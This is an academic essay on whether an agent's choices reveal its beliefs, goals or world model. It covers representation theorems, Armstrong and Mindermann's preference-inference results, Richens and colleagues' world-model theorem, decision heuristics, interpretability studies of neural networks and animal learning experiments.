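The philosopher Lyle Zynda argued in 2000 that even if a person's choices fit expected utility perfectly, this does not show that the person has probabilities in mind, because other kinds of belief, paired with other decision rules, would produce the same preferences. In the dice game, a player might rate confidence from 1 for impossible to 10 for certain, and rate rolling a 1 at 2.5 and rolling any other number at 8.5. These ratings add up to 11, while probabilities would add up to 1. But if the player subtracts 1 from each rating and divides by 9 before using it to weight the prizes, the results are 1/6 and 5/6, and the player makes the same bets as the mistaken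 player.

Even if this is only a change of units, like giving a temperature in Fahrenheit, an agent's preferences can also fit beliefs and desires it doesn't have. In Meacham and Weisberg's example, Sherlock Holmes maximises expected utility until a blow to the head gives him the beliefs and desires of his enemy Moriarty but leaves his preferences unchanged. He now wants to put Irene Adler in danger and is confident that a certain plan would do it, yet he still prefers the plan that keeps her safe. An observer who applied the theorem to his preferences would ascribe to him the beliefs and desires he had before the blow.

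Meacham and Weisberg argue that a critic who says no mind could be in such a state is adding a claim about how belief, desire and preference are connected, which the theorem doesn't supply. The example of the player with the old habit supports the same point and doesn't involve a head injury. Meacham and Weisberg also observe that one could represent a bank machine as a human teller with a tireless work ethic. Easwaran (2014), in *Decision Theory without Representation Theorems*, likewise holds that these theorems don't tie the constructed probabilities to a person's actual degrees of belief.

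Richens and colleagues give an example closer to machine learning, an agent that acts purely at random. One might be able to assign it a world model and a set of values, although acting at random doesn't require a world model.

Someone who wants to infer beliefs from preferences must therefore defend the connection between them separately. Meacham and Weisberg argue that the evidence is against this connection as a claim about actual people, because other theories, including Tversky and Kahneman's, predict choices better. A defender could claim only that expected utility theory is roughly right, but that leaves something like "people stake more on what they are more confident about", which we could know without a theorem. A defender could also say that the connection would hold for people who satisfied all the axioms, but psychologists have never studied such people, so they have no evidence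 about them.

### Belief as whatever best systematises behaviour

The best reply to these critics is that they misunderstand belief. On a view that philosophers such as David Lewis and Daniel Dennett have defended in different versions, to believe something is just to behave in ways that make the most sense when we ascribe that belief and suitable desires. If a degree of belief of 1/6 makes the most sense of what a player does, then that is the player's degree of belief, and there is no further question about what is in the player's head.

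This reply works badly for the players in the table if only their bets count as behaviour. The five players bet almost identically, so they would all have much the same belief, and the player with the old habit would believe the probability is 1/6 while telling everyone that the die has ten sides. It would also be hard to say that anyone had misapplied a belief. Meacham and Weisberg raise this objection against defining belief through a representation theorem. Anyone who has beliefs in the defined sense automatically maximises expected utility, so the advice to maximise it becomes empty. A player who gives up $2.20 a roll by taking A at $8 would be choosing correctly given the player's own beliefs and goals, whatever the player knew about the die.

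The reply is much stronger if behaviour includes what the players say, what they would do with other dice and how they act away from the game. A belief of 1/10 and one stubborn habit then explain the last player's behaviour better than a belief of 1/6 does. Someone who would follow the one-fifth rule with any die needs no belief about this die to do so. But on this broader version, the probability implied by a switching point is only one piece of evidence about belief, and the rest can outweigh it. The critics are still right in practice that an observer who has seen only the bets can't tell what the player believes.

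Neither version helps settle whether a player uses an estimate, because that is a question about mechanism and the reply defines belief without mentioning mechanisms.

### Why simplicity does not separate goals from decision rules

The players in the table differ in goals and decision rules as well as beliefs. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) show that goals and decision rules can vary widely without changing behaviour. They describe a person by a reward function, which says how good each action is in each state, and a *planner*, which turns any reward function into a policy. The planner includes all the person's biases and limitations, so a false belief about the die would be part of it. They make the observer's task as easy as possible by assuming the observer already knows the environment and the person's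 entire policy.

Even so, the policy rules out no reward function. For any policy and any reward function, there is a planner that ignores the reward and always produces that policy. This is a practical problem for a machine that tries to serve a person whose goals it has to infer. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier result by Everitt and colleagues, which shows that whatever the machine does, under some possible reward function it falls short by at least half of the largest possible shortfall.

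The natural response is to prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that generates the planner and the reward function. They then describe three absurd explanations that score very well. For the policy "A below $10, otherwise B", these are:

- the player wants nothing, and always follows "A below $10, otherwise B";
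- the player wants only to place exactly those bets, and always does what it most wants;
- the player wants only to avoid placing exactly those bets, and always does what it least wants.

The three absurd explanations are simple, meaning close to the shortest possible. Running a correct explanation's planner on its reward function generates the policy, so no correct explanation can be much shorter than the policy itself. Each absurd explanation consists of the policy and a few extra lines.

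Choices that fit a goal and a decision rule also fit the opposite goal with the opposite rule. Someone who wants money and picks the best bet for getting it behaves exactly like someone who wants to lose money and picks the worst bet for losing it. The second description adds only two minus signs, one to the goal and one to the rule, so we cannot tell a goal from its opposite by favoring the simpler explanation.

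These results depend on the programming language. One could design a language in which the right explanation is a single character, but one would have to know that explanation first. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore limit their claims to "reasonable" languages, in which steps such as reversing a sign or picking the largest of several numbers take little code.

Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the explanation of human behavior that people would accept is considerably more complex than the absurd ones. It would have to include the exact size of every bias. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and a full explanation would have to account for why the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. The explanation would also have to settle questions people disagree about, such as which choices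 count as irrational. Armstrong and Mindermann have no proof of the conjecture, but part of their evidence is that people have long failed to find a simple theory of human rationality.

The conjecture is less convincing for artificial agents. The agents in the 2025 experiment by Richens and colleagues needed very little code beyond their stored model of the environment, but the proof about absurd explanations applies to them too. If a short program generates the policy, the explanation that the agent wants nothing and does whatever this program outputs is about equally short. Simplicity would then not favor the true explanation over the absurd ones.

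### Assumptions that narrow the possibilities

People often agree when they judge one another's goals and mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share *normative assumptions*, which are assumptions they did not learn from observation alone. Researchers who want a machine to make such judgements have to give it some of these assumptions.

An observer could assume a decision rule. Much work on inferring goals assumes *noisy rationality*, on which the probability of an action rises exponentially with its value, so small mistakes are common and large ones rare. This rule fits a careless player but not the player with the old habit, who always takes A at $8. With a chance of 1/10 and a goal of winning money, bet B is worth $2.20 more than A, so a noisily rational player would choose B more often than not. An observer who kept the rule would have to change the belief or the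 goal to fit the bets, and would again infer the mistaken player or the risk-lover. Armstrong and Mindermann note that repeated errors make this kind of inference go wrong.

Another option is to assume the goal is known and infer the beliefs. Reddy, Dragan and Levine did this in *Where Do You Think You're Going?* (2018) for people who steer a machine without quite understanding how it responds. They assumed that a person's actions are noisily rational given what the person believes each action does, even if those beliefs are wrong. They then searched for the beliefs that made the observed actions most likely.

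Even when the person's goals were known, several different sets of expectations about what actions do often explained the same behaviour equally well. If the person has only one task, such as reaching a target, the observer can explain any behaviour by supposing that the person expects every action to lead straight to the target. The researchers therefore observed the same person on several tasks with different goals, so that one set of expectations had to explain the behaviour on all of them. They also required the person's expectations to be limited to results that some available action could really produce.

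In simulations, Reddy and colleagues recovered the mistaken beliefs accurately, and both remedies helped. But they had programmed the simulated users to act almost optimally on those beliefs, so the simulations could not test whether people do the same. They also studied 12 people playing *Lunar Lander*, a game in which the player guides a spacecraft to the ground. The inferred beliefs explained the players' actions better than the game's true physics did, and the researchers used them to work out where a player was trying to go and to help the craft get there. This is some evidence that the players misunderstood the physics, but weaker evidence that they consulted a mistaken picture of it when they steered, since bad steering habits could produce similar actions. In the dice game, someone making the same assumptions would infer a belief of 1/6 from every switch at $10.

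Reddy and colleagues found that the right beliefs were usually too difficult to recover when the goal was also unknown. The remaining option is to infer several things at once but restrict what each can be. Armstrong and Mindermann describe how Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman in 2015 inferred people's preferences together with particular biases, such as short-sighted planning and a strong preference for immediate rewards. Armstrong and Mindermann also describe a method that starts with a noisily rational planner and gradually adapts it to fit someone who makes systematic errors.

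Restrictions of this kind can give a precise but wrong answer. If an observer of the dice game assumes that players maximise expected value and that the exponent on money lies between 0.8 and 1, a switch at $10 implies a belief between 0.167 and 0.216. This narrow range excludes 1/10, the belief held by three of the five players in the table.

### What success-or-failure goals remove

The theorem by Richens and colleagues avoids part of this trouble because an agent either achieves a goal or fails, with no larger or smaller prizes. In the worn button example, a correct bet by the robot on "at most k starts" counts the same as a correct bet on "more than k starts".

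Attitudes to risk make no difference when the only outcomes are success and failure. If success is worth v more than failure, an alternative with a 0.569 chance of success is worth 0.569v more than certain failure, and one with a 0.431 chance is worth 0.431v more. The first is better for every positive v, so the observer does not have to guess an exponent and could tell the risk-lover from the mistaken player.

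Distorting the probabilities also has no effect on the agent's choices if it distorts them only in the final comparison. Tversky and Kahneman's weights rise with the probability, so the likelier alternative always has the higher weight. The choices can change if the agent distorts the chance of each press before working out the rest. A robot that knows the chance is 0.1 but treats it as 0.186 would keep betting on "more than k" until k reached 9, giving an estimate of 0.17. At k = 8, the alternative it picked would have a true chance of only 0.058, and its regret would be 0.94. A robot with a regret limit of 0.3 could not behave like this, so here the theorem's competence requirement rules out the distortion.

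A competent agent can still make errors that cancel out. Suppose a robot internally estimates that the button works on one press in five, but a bug in its planning routine makes it count only 25 of the 50 presses. For 25 attempts with a chance of 0.2, the probability of at most 4 starts is 0.421 and the probability of at most 5 is 0.617. The robot therefore switches at 5, where a perfect robot would, and its regret is zero. The observer's estimate of 0.09 is close to the button's true probability but less than half of the robot's own estimate. For any even number of presses, this robot's switching point differs from the best possible one by at most 1.

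With a success-or-failure goal, different beliefs can no longer fit the same choices by being paired with different attitudes to risk, but they can still do so by being paired with different decision rules. The robot might also have no beliefs at all and simply be following a list. Attitudes to risk drop out only if the agent's goal is exactly the one the observer states. A robot that also preferred not to raise its left arm, for example, would be weighing something the observer had left out.

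### An agent that is nearly optimal by its own model

In the variant of the theorem that aims at the agent's beliefs, the limit on regret no longer refers to the real environment. The new condition applies inside the agent's own world model, M:

chance of success under M with the agent's policy ≥ (1 − δ) × the best chance of success under M.

Here δ is the largest fraction by which the agent's policy may fall short, judged by the agent's own beliefs. The same proof holds because no step requires the probabilities to be the real ones. The procedure now returns the transition probabilities in M, with the same limit on the error. If a robot wrongly believes that the button works on one press in five and acts sensibly on that belief, it will switch at 10 in 50 presses instead of 5, and the observer will estimate the probability as 9.5/50 = 0.19.

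Richens and colleagues point out that this has advantages over Savage's theorem. It needs only the agent's policy, which gives the option the agent likes best, whereas Savage's theorem needs a complete ranking of the options. It also allows the agent to act somewhat inconsistently with its beliefs, perhaps because it plans badly, as long as δ limits the inconsistency.

But the condition already assumes the link between belief and choice that is in question. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that it "amounts to assuming the agent has a world model". It also assumes that the agent's choices closely follow that model, which is false for the robot with the planning bug. At k = 5, the robot bets on "at most 5 starts". By its own estimate of 0.2, the chance of that in 50 presses is 0.048, so its regret under its own model is about 0.95. With δ that large, the guaranteed limit on the error is about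 0.25, which is more than the probability the observer wants to find. An observer who assumed a small δ would report 0.09 as the robot's belief, when the robot's estimate is 0.2.

In the dice game, an observer can conclude that the player's belief is exactly 1/6 only by assuming that the player applies that belief when choosing. Let δ now be the largest fraction of expected winnings that a player gives up by the player's own estimate. If the player switches at $10, the ratio p/(1 − p) must lie between (1 − δ)/5 and 1/(5(1 − δ)). If δ is 0, the belief must be 1/6. If δ is 0.1, it lies between about 0.153 and 0.182. The player with the old habit knows that the chance is 1/10 and still takes A just below $10, where A is worth $5 and B almost $9, and so gives up about 0.44 of the expected winnings. An observer who allows for a δ that large can conclude only that the belief lies between 0.1 and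 about 0.265.

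## Rules of thumb that never consult the probability

The robot with the planning bug uses its estimate of the button's chance badly, but another robot could place the same bets with no estimate at all. For goals of 50 presses, it stores a rule that only compares k with 5. It chooses "at most k starts" when k is 5 or more, and "more than k starts" otherwise. An observer who sees the robot switch at 5 gets the same estimate as before, 0.09, for a button whose true chance is 0.1. The robot's regret is zero on every goal of this kind, the same as for a robot that works out the binomial chances.

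### Where the 5 came from

The 5 could have reached the robot in several ways.

- An engineer who knew that the chance was 0.1 calculated the median and typed it in.
- The robot tried both arms many times at each k and kept the one that succeeded more often. The closest contest is at k = 4, where the right arm wins 57 per cent of the time, and about 200 trials would usually settle it.
- The maker built 51 robots with thresholds from 0 to 50 and kept the most successful.

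The engineer used a probability. In the other two histories nobody ever had a figure for how often the button worked, but its behaviour still determined the threshold. If it had worked on one press in five, all three histories would very probably have ended with a threshold of 10. The observer can infer the button's chance of working from the threshold because that chance helped to set it. The chance stopped influencing the threshold when the robot went into service, so the robot will keep switching at 5 even if the button wears down further.

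One could object that the 5 is an estimate in different units, since 5/50 = 0.1. If someone changes it to 10, the robot bets as though the button worked on one press in five. Its bets shift in the right direction, which looks like goal-serving use.

The answer depends on what else the robot uses the 5 for. A robot that stores the chance and faces a goal of 100 presses can multiply 0.1 by 100 and switch at 10. The robot with the stored instruction has nothing to apply to 100 presses. Its maker could add a second instruction with a threshold of 10, but changing the 5 would not change the 10. A robot that keeps a single number c and switches at about c × n for every n does use an estimate, whatever its maker calls c. The more different goals depend on a stored number, the stronger the case for calling it an estimate of the chance. For a robot with only one kind of goal, I doubt the question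 has a definite answer.

### Values learned by trial and error

Many artificial agents learn in a way that resembles the second history. In model-free reinforcement learning, an agent keeps a running score, called an *action value*, for each action in each situation, and picks the action with the highest score. Researchers call these values *cached* because the agent looks them up instead of working them out each time.

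Suppose such a learner plays kosti's dice game with bet B fixed at $8. After each roll, it moves the value of the bet it made 1 per cent of the way towards the amount it won. If the value of bet A is $5, a win of $50 raises it by $0.45 and a loss lowers it by $0.05. Bet A wins one roll in ten, so ten rolls bring on average one rise of $0.45 and nine falls of $0.05. These cancel out, so the value stays near $5. The value of bet B settles near $7.20 in the same way, and the learner picks B.

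The learner has never counted the 1s, and it doesn't store a probability. The probability of 1/10 affected the $5 value, but a $25 prize with a probability of 1/5 would have produced the same value. Someone who read the $5 inside the learner could not recover the probability without also knowing the prize.

When rewards come later, the agent moves an action's stored value towards the immediate reward plus the best value stored for the state that the action led to. Over many attempts, value spreads backwards from the goal to the actions that lead there. The agent can then follow a good route without predicting which state comes next.

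Cached values are closer to probabilities when a goal is either achieved or missed. If success counts as 1 and failure as 0, the value of raising the left arm for "at most 5 starts" settles near 0.616, the chance of success. The learner then stores a probability and acts on it, but it is the chance of achieving a whole goal, with a separate value for each k. Changing the 0.616 to 0.3 would reverse the choice at k = 5 without affecting the choices at k = 4 and k = 6, whereas changing an estimate of the button's chance could shift all of them together.

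This affects how to read Richens and colleagues' conclusion, drawn from their theorem, that there is no model-free path to general agents. If a learner with cached values met the theorem's conditions, it would have a world model only in the sense that its policy encoded one, and it could still choose every action by looking up scores. Zhu says more cautiously that learning a policy need not involve explicit world modelling, although good decisions often require an agent to capture relevant parts of the environment implicitly.

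### What wide competence rules out

A stored threshold fails badly when the robot applies it to the wrong button. Suppose a new button works half the time. At k = 10, the robot follows the instruction and bets on "at most 10 starts in 50". The chance of that is about one in 84,000, while "more than 10" is almost certain. The robot's regret is about 0.99999.

Much smaller differences between buttons can also make a fixed threshold fail. If the permitted regret is 0.3, a threshold of 5 stays within that limit only for buttons with a chance between about 0.084 and 0.123. An agent that stays within the limit on both the worn and new buttons must treat them differently, so its policy must be sensitive to p. This part of the argument from competence is sound. Richens and colleagues accept that people often generalise through quick heuristics instead of deliberate planning, but hold that what any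 agent can learn about the world still limits how far it can generalise.

The robot can, however, treat the buttons differently by storing a 5 for one and a 25 for the other. The environment in the 2025 experiment had at most 500 possible transitions. A table of 500 well-chosen whole numbers would give zero regret on every goal that concerns 50 attempts at a single transition, and an observer could recover all 500 probabilities to within 0.02. Wide competence therefore excludes a single rule that ignores p, but not a set of thresholds each suited to its own transition.

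A defender of world models could reply that such a table soon becomes unmanageable. Covering every number of attempts from 1 to 50 would take 25,000 thresholds. Goals that compare two transitions, such as "the pump starts more often than the alarm sounds", would add 124,750 pairs for each number of attempts. An agent with a model could handle all these goals with the same 500 probabilities. An agent that has little memory, or that succeeds at kinds of goals it never met in training, is unlikely to be using separate thresholds.

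This is a good reply, but it relies on facts about the agent's memory and training that aren't part of the theorem. The proof requires the agent to be competent on only about n goals for each transition, and one threshold is enough for that. Richens and colleagues suggest that learning a small set of simple tasks could, in principle, give an agent enough knowledge to generalise to any task. The table contains that knowledge, but to use it on a new kind of goal, an agent would have to turn the thresholds back into probabilities and plan with them, and a robot that only looks up thresholds can do neither.

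### Catching a ball without predicting where it will land

The theorem's goals require an agent to commit with its first action. Many everyday tasks let an agent correct itself along the way, so a simple rule can work in a wide range of conditions. Richens and colleagues cite the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who proposed in 1991 that the world is its own best model and that intelligent behaviour can emerge from a continuous loop of perception and action.

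For example, a fielder can catch a high ball by watching it fall and running so that the angle of gaze stays the same. The table shows the path of a ball that peaks at 20 metres and moves forward at 6 metres a second. It leaves out air resistance and the fielder's height, and uses 10 metres per second squared for gravity. Distances start from the point below the ball's peak.

| Seconds after the peak | Ball's height (m) | Ball's distance (m) | Fielder's distance (m) |
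|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 0 | 8 |
| 1 | 15 | 6 | 12 |
| 1.5 | 8.75 | 9 | 12.5 |
| 2 | 0 | 12 | 12 |

In every row before the last, the ball's height is 2.5 times the gap between ball and fielder. When the height reaches zero, the gap must too, so the fielder and the ball arrive together. The fielder doesn't need to know the ball's speed or the strength of gravity. If a gust slows the ball to 4 metres per second after the first second, it lands at 10 metres, and the fielder gets there by following the same rule.

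The fielder follows a rule and never calculates where the ball will land. After one second, the fielder is at 12 metres, which is exactly the landing point, so an observer might infer that the fielder predicted it. But over the next half-second the fielder runs on to 12.5 metres and then has to come back, whereas someone who had calculated the landing point would have stopped at 12.

Peter McLeod and Zoltan Dienes filmed skilled fielders for their 1996 study, *Do Fielders Know Where to Go to Catch the Ball or Only How to Get There?* The fielders followed a related rule, running so that their angle of gaze rose at a controlled rate. They ran through the landing place as the ball arrived, rather than running there and waiting.

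No rule of this kind would help the robot at the control panel, because the robot must raise an arm before the first press. The theorem's goals test judgement in advance, and an agent could fail all of them and still be excellent at tasks like catching.

### A rule for choosing between gambles

People who choose between gambles also have to commit themselves before they see any results. In 2006, Brandstätter, Gigerenzer and Hertwig, in *The Priority Heuristic*, proposed that they often do so without multiplying prizes by chances. For two gambles that each offer two possible gains, the rule has three steps:

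1. Compare the smallest prizes. If they differ by at least a tenth of the largest prize on offer, take the gamble with the better one.
2. Otherwise, compare the chances of getting the smallest prize. If they differ by at least 10 percentage points, take the gamble with the lower chance.
3. Otherwise, take the gamble with the larger top prize.

The tenth in the first step is rounded to a simple number such as 10, 20 or 50.

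One of their examples offers a choice between an 80 per cent chance of 4,000, with nothing otherwise, and 3,000 for certain. A tenth of 4,000 is 400, which rounds to 500, and the smallest prizes, 0 and 3,000, differ by far more than that. The rule therefore picks the certain 3,000 without using the 80 per cent chance. Most people (80 per cent) made the same choice. An observer who assumed that they wanted as much money as possible would infer that they put the chance of winning the 4,000 below 3,000/4,000, or 75 per cent.

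The rule can also produce an implied probability that has nothing to do with the true one. Suppose the certain sum starts at zero and rises. Someone who follows the rule switches to it at 500, when the first step becomes decisive, and the implied probability is 500/4,000 = 0.125. The switch comes at the same point whether the chance of 4,000 is 7 per cent or 25 per cent. (The rule is meant for difficult choices, which roughly means that neither expected value is more than twice the other, and this range stays within that limit.)

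The heuristic's second step compares probabilities, but only to check whether one is clearly lower. Brandstätter and colleagues use the heuristic to question the idea that people overweight small chances. That idea assumes people multiply some weight by some value, so it is an interpretation of their choices, "not the empirical phenomenon itself".

They tested the rule on 260 problems from four earlier studies, counting how often it predicted the majority's choice. It was right in all 14 problems from one study and in 87, 89 and 85 per cent of those from the others, or 87 per cent overall. Three rival theories that weight prizes and add them up scored between 69 and 79 per cent, with parameters taken from other sets of problems.

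The heuristic can even produce choices that fit no probabilities. In a 1969 experiment by Tversky, most people preferred a 29 per cent chance of $5.00 to a 33 per cent chance of $4.75. Most also preferred the larger prize at each of three more small steps, the last of which ended at a 46 per cent chance of $4.00. But 63 per cent preferred that last gamble to the first. No theory that gives each gamble a fixed value can predict this circle. The heuristic does predict it, because neighbouring chances differ by less than 10 percentage points while those at the two ends differ by 17.

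The rule does much worse when one gamble is far better than the other. For example, it picks an 86 per cent chance of 19 over a 74 per cent chance of 88, but most people chose the second. In such easy cases, calculating expected value predicted choices about as well as the more elaborate theories did.

People whose choices match expected value may not have calculated it. *Testing process predictions of models of risky choice* cites a study by Cokely and Kelley in which people described their thinking aloud. Such choices rarely came from calculating expected value. People more often remarked that one prize was much larger, or that a 30 per cent chance "just won't happen".

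*Testing process predictions of models of risky choice* also considers simple rules that do trade one advantage against another. One averages each gamble's possible prizes and ignores their probabilities.

### The case against the priority heuristic

Critics have examined both how people read the gambles and what they choose. *Process Models Deserve Process Data* (Johnson, Schulte-Mecklenbeck and Willemsen, 2008) tested the steps that the heuristic describes. Someone who follows the heuristic should look across gambles, from one's smallest prize to the other's, while someone who weights prizes by their chances should look back and forth between each prize and its chance. People often looked back and forth between prizes and their chances, which the heuristic failed to account for.

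Brandstätter, Gigerenzer and Hertwig, in *Postscript*, reply that only 3 of 28 tests went significantly against them, though they agree that this one matters more than most. They point out that everyone has to read the problem before choosing. Allowing for that reading, they expect 42 to 50 per cent of eye or mouse movements to go between a prize and its probability under the heuristic, against 57 per cent under expected utility. Because the two predictions are so close, frequent movements of this kind are equally weak evidence for multiplication and for the heuristic.

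The evidence from new gambles is harder to answer. After earlier failures of the priority heuristic, Brandstätter and colleagues argued that people have an "adaptive toolbox" of specialised heuristics and use the priority heuristic only when simpler ones fail. Birnbaum (2008), in *New tests of cumulative prospect theory and the priority heuristic*, therefore designed choices that avoided the exceptions they had listed. In the pair below, each gamble is a draw from 100 tickets.

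| Safer gamble | Riskier gamble | Heuristic picks | Estimated share who prefer the riskier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 tickets for $66, 10 for $8, 10 for $7 | 60 for $92, 10 for $90, 30 for $7 | Safer | 90% |
| 70 for $66, 10 for $63, 20 for $7 | 70 for $92, 20 for $8, 10 for $7 | Riskier | 34% |

The smallest prize is always $7, so someone following the heuristic would compare the chances of winning $7 and pick the gamble with fewer $7 tickets. Most people did the opposite both times. The percentages allow for people who answered differently when they saw the same choice again. In three more pairs of this design, preferences also shifted in the opposite direction from the heuristic's prediction.

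Birnbaum also tested directly whether people ignore the chances that the heuristic leaves out. Suppose one gamble pays $50 or $20 and the other pays $100 or $5. The smallest prizes differ by $15, more than a tenth of $100, so the heuristic predicts that people will choose the first gamble whatever the chances are. If the larger prize in each gamble has a 90 per cent chance, the expected values are $47 and $90.50, and if it has a 10 per cent chance, they are $23 and $14.50. In tests of this form, changing the chances strongly affected people's choices, even though the expected values stayed within the range where the heuristic is meant to apply.

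Birnbaum (2010) examined the whole family of rules that compare one feature at a time and found systematic violations of three properties that all these rules share. A search for the circular preferences that one of these rules predicts found none.

Brandstätter and colleagues can always add another rule to their toolbox, and they acknowledge that they have yet to specify what makes people use each one. Until they do, the toolbox is hard to test. The priority heuristic is probably wrong as a general account of how people choose. But Birnbaum's results do not restore the standard picture, since they also contradict Tversky and Kahneman's theory, in which people weight the chances. And the 87 per cent still shows how closely a rule without multiplication can track choices that others had explained by weighting and adding. *Utility-free heuristic models of two-option choice can mimic predictions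 of utility-stage models* makes a similar case for a different rule, in which a person finds the feature on which two options differ most and picks the option that is better on that feature.

### Narrow rules in neural networks

Networks can also predict accurately without using the general law that an observer might expect. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer, the kind of network used in language models, on simulated planetary orbits, and it predicted the planets' later positions well. They then trained it a little further to give the force acting on a planet, and searched for a formula that described its answers. The formula was not Newton's law of gravitation, and it changed from one sample of solar systems to another. They concluded that the network behaved as if it had learned heuristics that suited its original task but did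 not carry over to others.

The test is limited because a network might contain something close to Newton's law but fail to use it after brief retraining. But predicting the orbits doesn't require the law. A planet that has traced part of an ellipse will trace the rest, so a network can learn to continue the curve without representing masses or forces.

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin and colleagues (2024) looked inside several language models as they solved simple sums, and found many neurons that each followed a narrow rule, responding to a limited pattern such as an answer within a certain range. No single rule was enough to give the answer, but together the rules usually favoured the right one. A model that works this way can look from the outside as if it uses the method taught in schools.

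Other networks do learn a general method. *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Nanda et al., 2023) studied a small transformer that learned clock arithmetic, where the count returns to zero after the highest number. The transformer first memorised its training examples. With more training, it learned to treat the numbers as rotations and add the angles, which also gave the right answers for sums it had never seen. Some networks trained on Othello likewise appear to track the board position and use it to choose moves.

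These studies show that the form of a network's solution can depend on the task and on how long training lasts. In the clock-face network, the memorised answers and the rotations agreed on every training example, so an observer who looked only at those examples would have missed the change from one to the other. The studies concern orbits, sums and games, so they don't settle how a network would bet on the worn button.

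## Facts the agent knows but does not apply

An agent can follow a poor rule even though it knows the fact that would correct it. The player with the old habit knows that the die has ten sides but still switches at $10, the right point for a six-sided die. kosti left this possibility open at the end of the post. It is harder to establish than ignorance because the bets don't reflect the knowledge, so the observer needs other evidence of it.

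It is also easy to wrongly accuse an agent of failing to apply a fact it knows. The player makes this mistake only if they know the chance when they choose, want the money, and still take the worse bet. If they work out the chance an hour later, they have made a different mistake. A player who doesn't care about the money may not have made a mistake at all.

### How an observer could tell

The easiest evidence to get is the player's own report. The observer asks for the chance of a 1, and the player says one in ten. But the player may never have thought about the die before, and may have counted the sides just to answer the question. Asking before the bet doesn't solve the problem, since the question may prompt the player to use a fact they would not otherwise have used. Language models add a further difficulty. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) cites research suggesting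 that they cannot report their confidence in a claim in a way that satisfies the basic axioms of probability.

The observer could instead set a different task that needs the same fact, such as Savage's choice between betting on the die and betting on the urn for the same prize. If 15 per cent of the balls are red, someone who puts the chance of a 1 at 1/10 takes the urn, and someone who puts it at 1/6 takes the die. But the player may succeed for a reason unrelated to the die, such as a liking for urns. In a longer task, the agent may also learn the fact along the way, in which case its success would not show what it knew before.

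An observer can inspect a machine's internal activity. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) describes a language model navigating a grid. Probes recovered a coarse map from its internal activity, with the approximate positions of the agent and its goal, and its moves were broadly consistent with that map. But information that a probe can extract may not be accessible to the agent. Researchers also train many probes on the right answers, and Richens and colleagues warn that this can make it unclear whether the world model is in the agent, the probe or the two together.

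These kinds of evidence fail for different reasons, so they are stronger together. If the player says one in ten, takes the urn, and tells a friend to choose bet B at $8, ignorance no longer plausibly explains the $10 switch.

### What the old habit costs

At a prize of $8, the player gives up $2.20 a game by taking bet A. The player chooses wrongly only when y is between $5.56 and $10. If y is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $20, this happens in about 22 per cent of games. The loss rises steadily from nothing to $4 within that range, so it averages $2 there and about $0.44 over all games. The player therefore wins $9.25 a game on average, compared with $9.69 for a player with the right switching point.

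A loss of this size is hard to notice. On a single roll at $8, bet A pays $50 more than bet B one time in ten and $8 less the rest of the time. A player who compared the results of both bets would need about 250 rolls before B's average advantage of $2.20 per roll reached two standard errors, so a bad habit can last a long time.

### A robot that knows the button but misjudges the odds

Planning can go wrong in a similar way. Suppose the robot at the control panel knows that the worn button starts the pump on one press in ten, but its planning routine counts every press twice. Given a goal of 50 presses, it works out the odds for 100. The median number of starts in 100 presses is 10, so the robot bets on "more than k starts" up to k = 9 and switches at 10. The observer computes 9.5/50 = 0.19, almost twice the 0.1 that the robot knows.

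The robot's choices are very poor near the switch. At k = 9, the chance of at most 9 starts in 50 presses is 0.9755 and the chance of more than 9 is 0.0245. The robot picks the less likely alternative, so its regret is 1 − 0.0245/0.9755, or about 0.975.

A robot that plans correctly but believes the button works on one press in five would also switch at 10. With 100 presses, both robots would switch at 20. The observer could tell them apart by reading the stored figure, which is 0.1 in one and 0.2 in the other.

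Richens and colleagues acknowledge that their method may underestimate what an agent knows, and they have this kind of case in mind. The probability the method returns can still be too high, as it is here. Their theorem holds for the robot that counts double, but with a regret of 0.975 it guarantees only that the error is below about 0.27, nearly three times the chance itself. Their 2025 experiment did not test this kind of planner, because its agents calculated correctly and their mistakes came from the probabilities they had stored.

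### Rats with no reason to hurry

Sometimes knowledge stays hidden because the agent has no use for it. In 1930, the psychologists Edward Tolman and Charles Honzik ran three groups of hungry rats through a maze with 14 choice points. One group always found food at the end and made fewer and fewer wrong turns. Another group never found any and improved only a little. The third group found no food for ten days and then found some on the eleventh. The next day, they made about as few wrong turns as the group that had always found food. Psychologists call this *latent learning*.

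One meal could not have taught the rats the layout. The rats' behavior also doesn't fit the simplest learner with cached values, which passes value back one step each time it acts. After the first meal, such a learner would have raised only the value of the last turn, and it would have needed about 14 rewarded runs to raise the value of the first turn. A learner that credited every turn in a successful run would be faster, but it would credit the wrong turns along with the right ones.

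A sceptic could reply that leaving the maze was a small reward that had taught the rats which way to turn, and that food only gave them a reason to go that way. This would weaken the case that the rats had a map of the maze, but they would still have known the way before they showed it.

Unlike the player with the old habit, the rats made no mistake. Before the food appeared, they lost little or nothing by taking a wrong turn. An observer who treated their wandering as an attempt to reach the end would have assumed a goal the rats didn't have, and so underestimated what they knew.

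### Guessing in proportion

Probability matching looks more like a real failure. In a typical experiment, one of two lights comes on in each trial and the participant has to guess which. If the red light comes on at random in 70 per cent of trials, always guessing red would be right 70 per cent of the time. Many people instead guess red in about 70 per cent of trials, and are right only 58 per cent of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58). Their regret is 1 − 0.58/0.70, or about 0.17.

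These people may not know the probability they seem to misapply, even though an observer can read it from how often they guess red. Someone who always guesses whichever light came on last will also guess red 70 per cent of the time and be right 58 per cent of the time. This requires remembering only the previous trial, without estimating the probability.

People who do know the figure may doubt that the order is random. If the lights follow a pattern, someone who finds it can be right every time, and 70 per cent only summarises the sequence they hope to predict. Wolfgang Gaissmaier and Lael Schooler reported in 2008 that people who matched when the order was random were more likely to find a pattern when there was one. This suggests that at least some matching comes from a sensible search for a pattern.

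Searching for a pattern doesn't fully excuse the guesses, though. Participants see which light comes on whatever they guess, so they can look for a pattern while guessing red every time. Searching lowers their score only if they bet on hunches they haven't yet confirmed. The clearest failure to apply a known fact would be someone who accepts that the order is random, knows that red is more likely, and still guesses the other light on three trials in ten.

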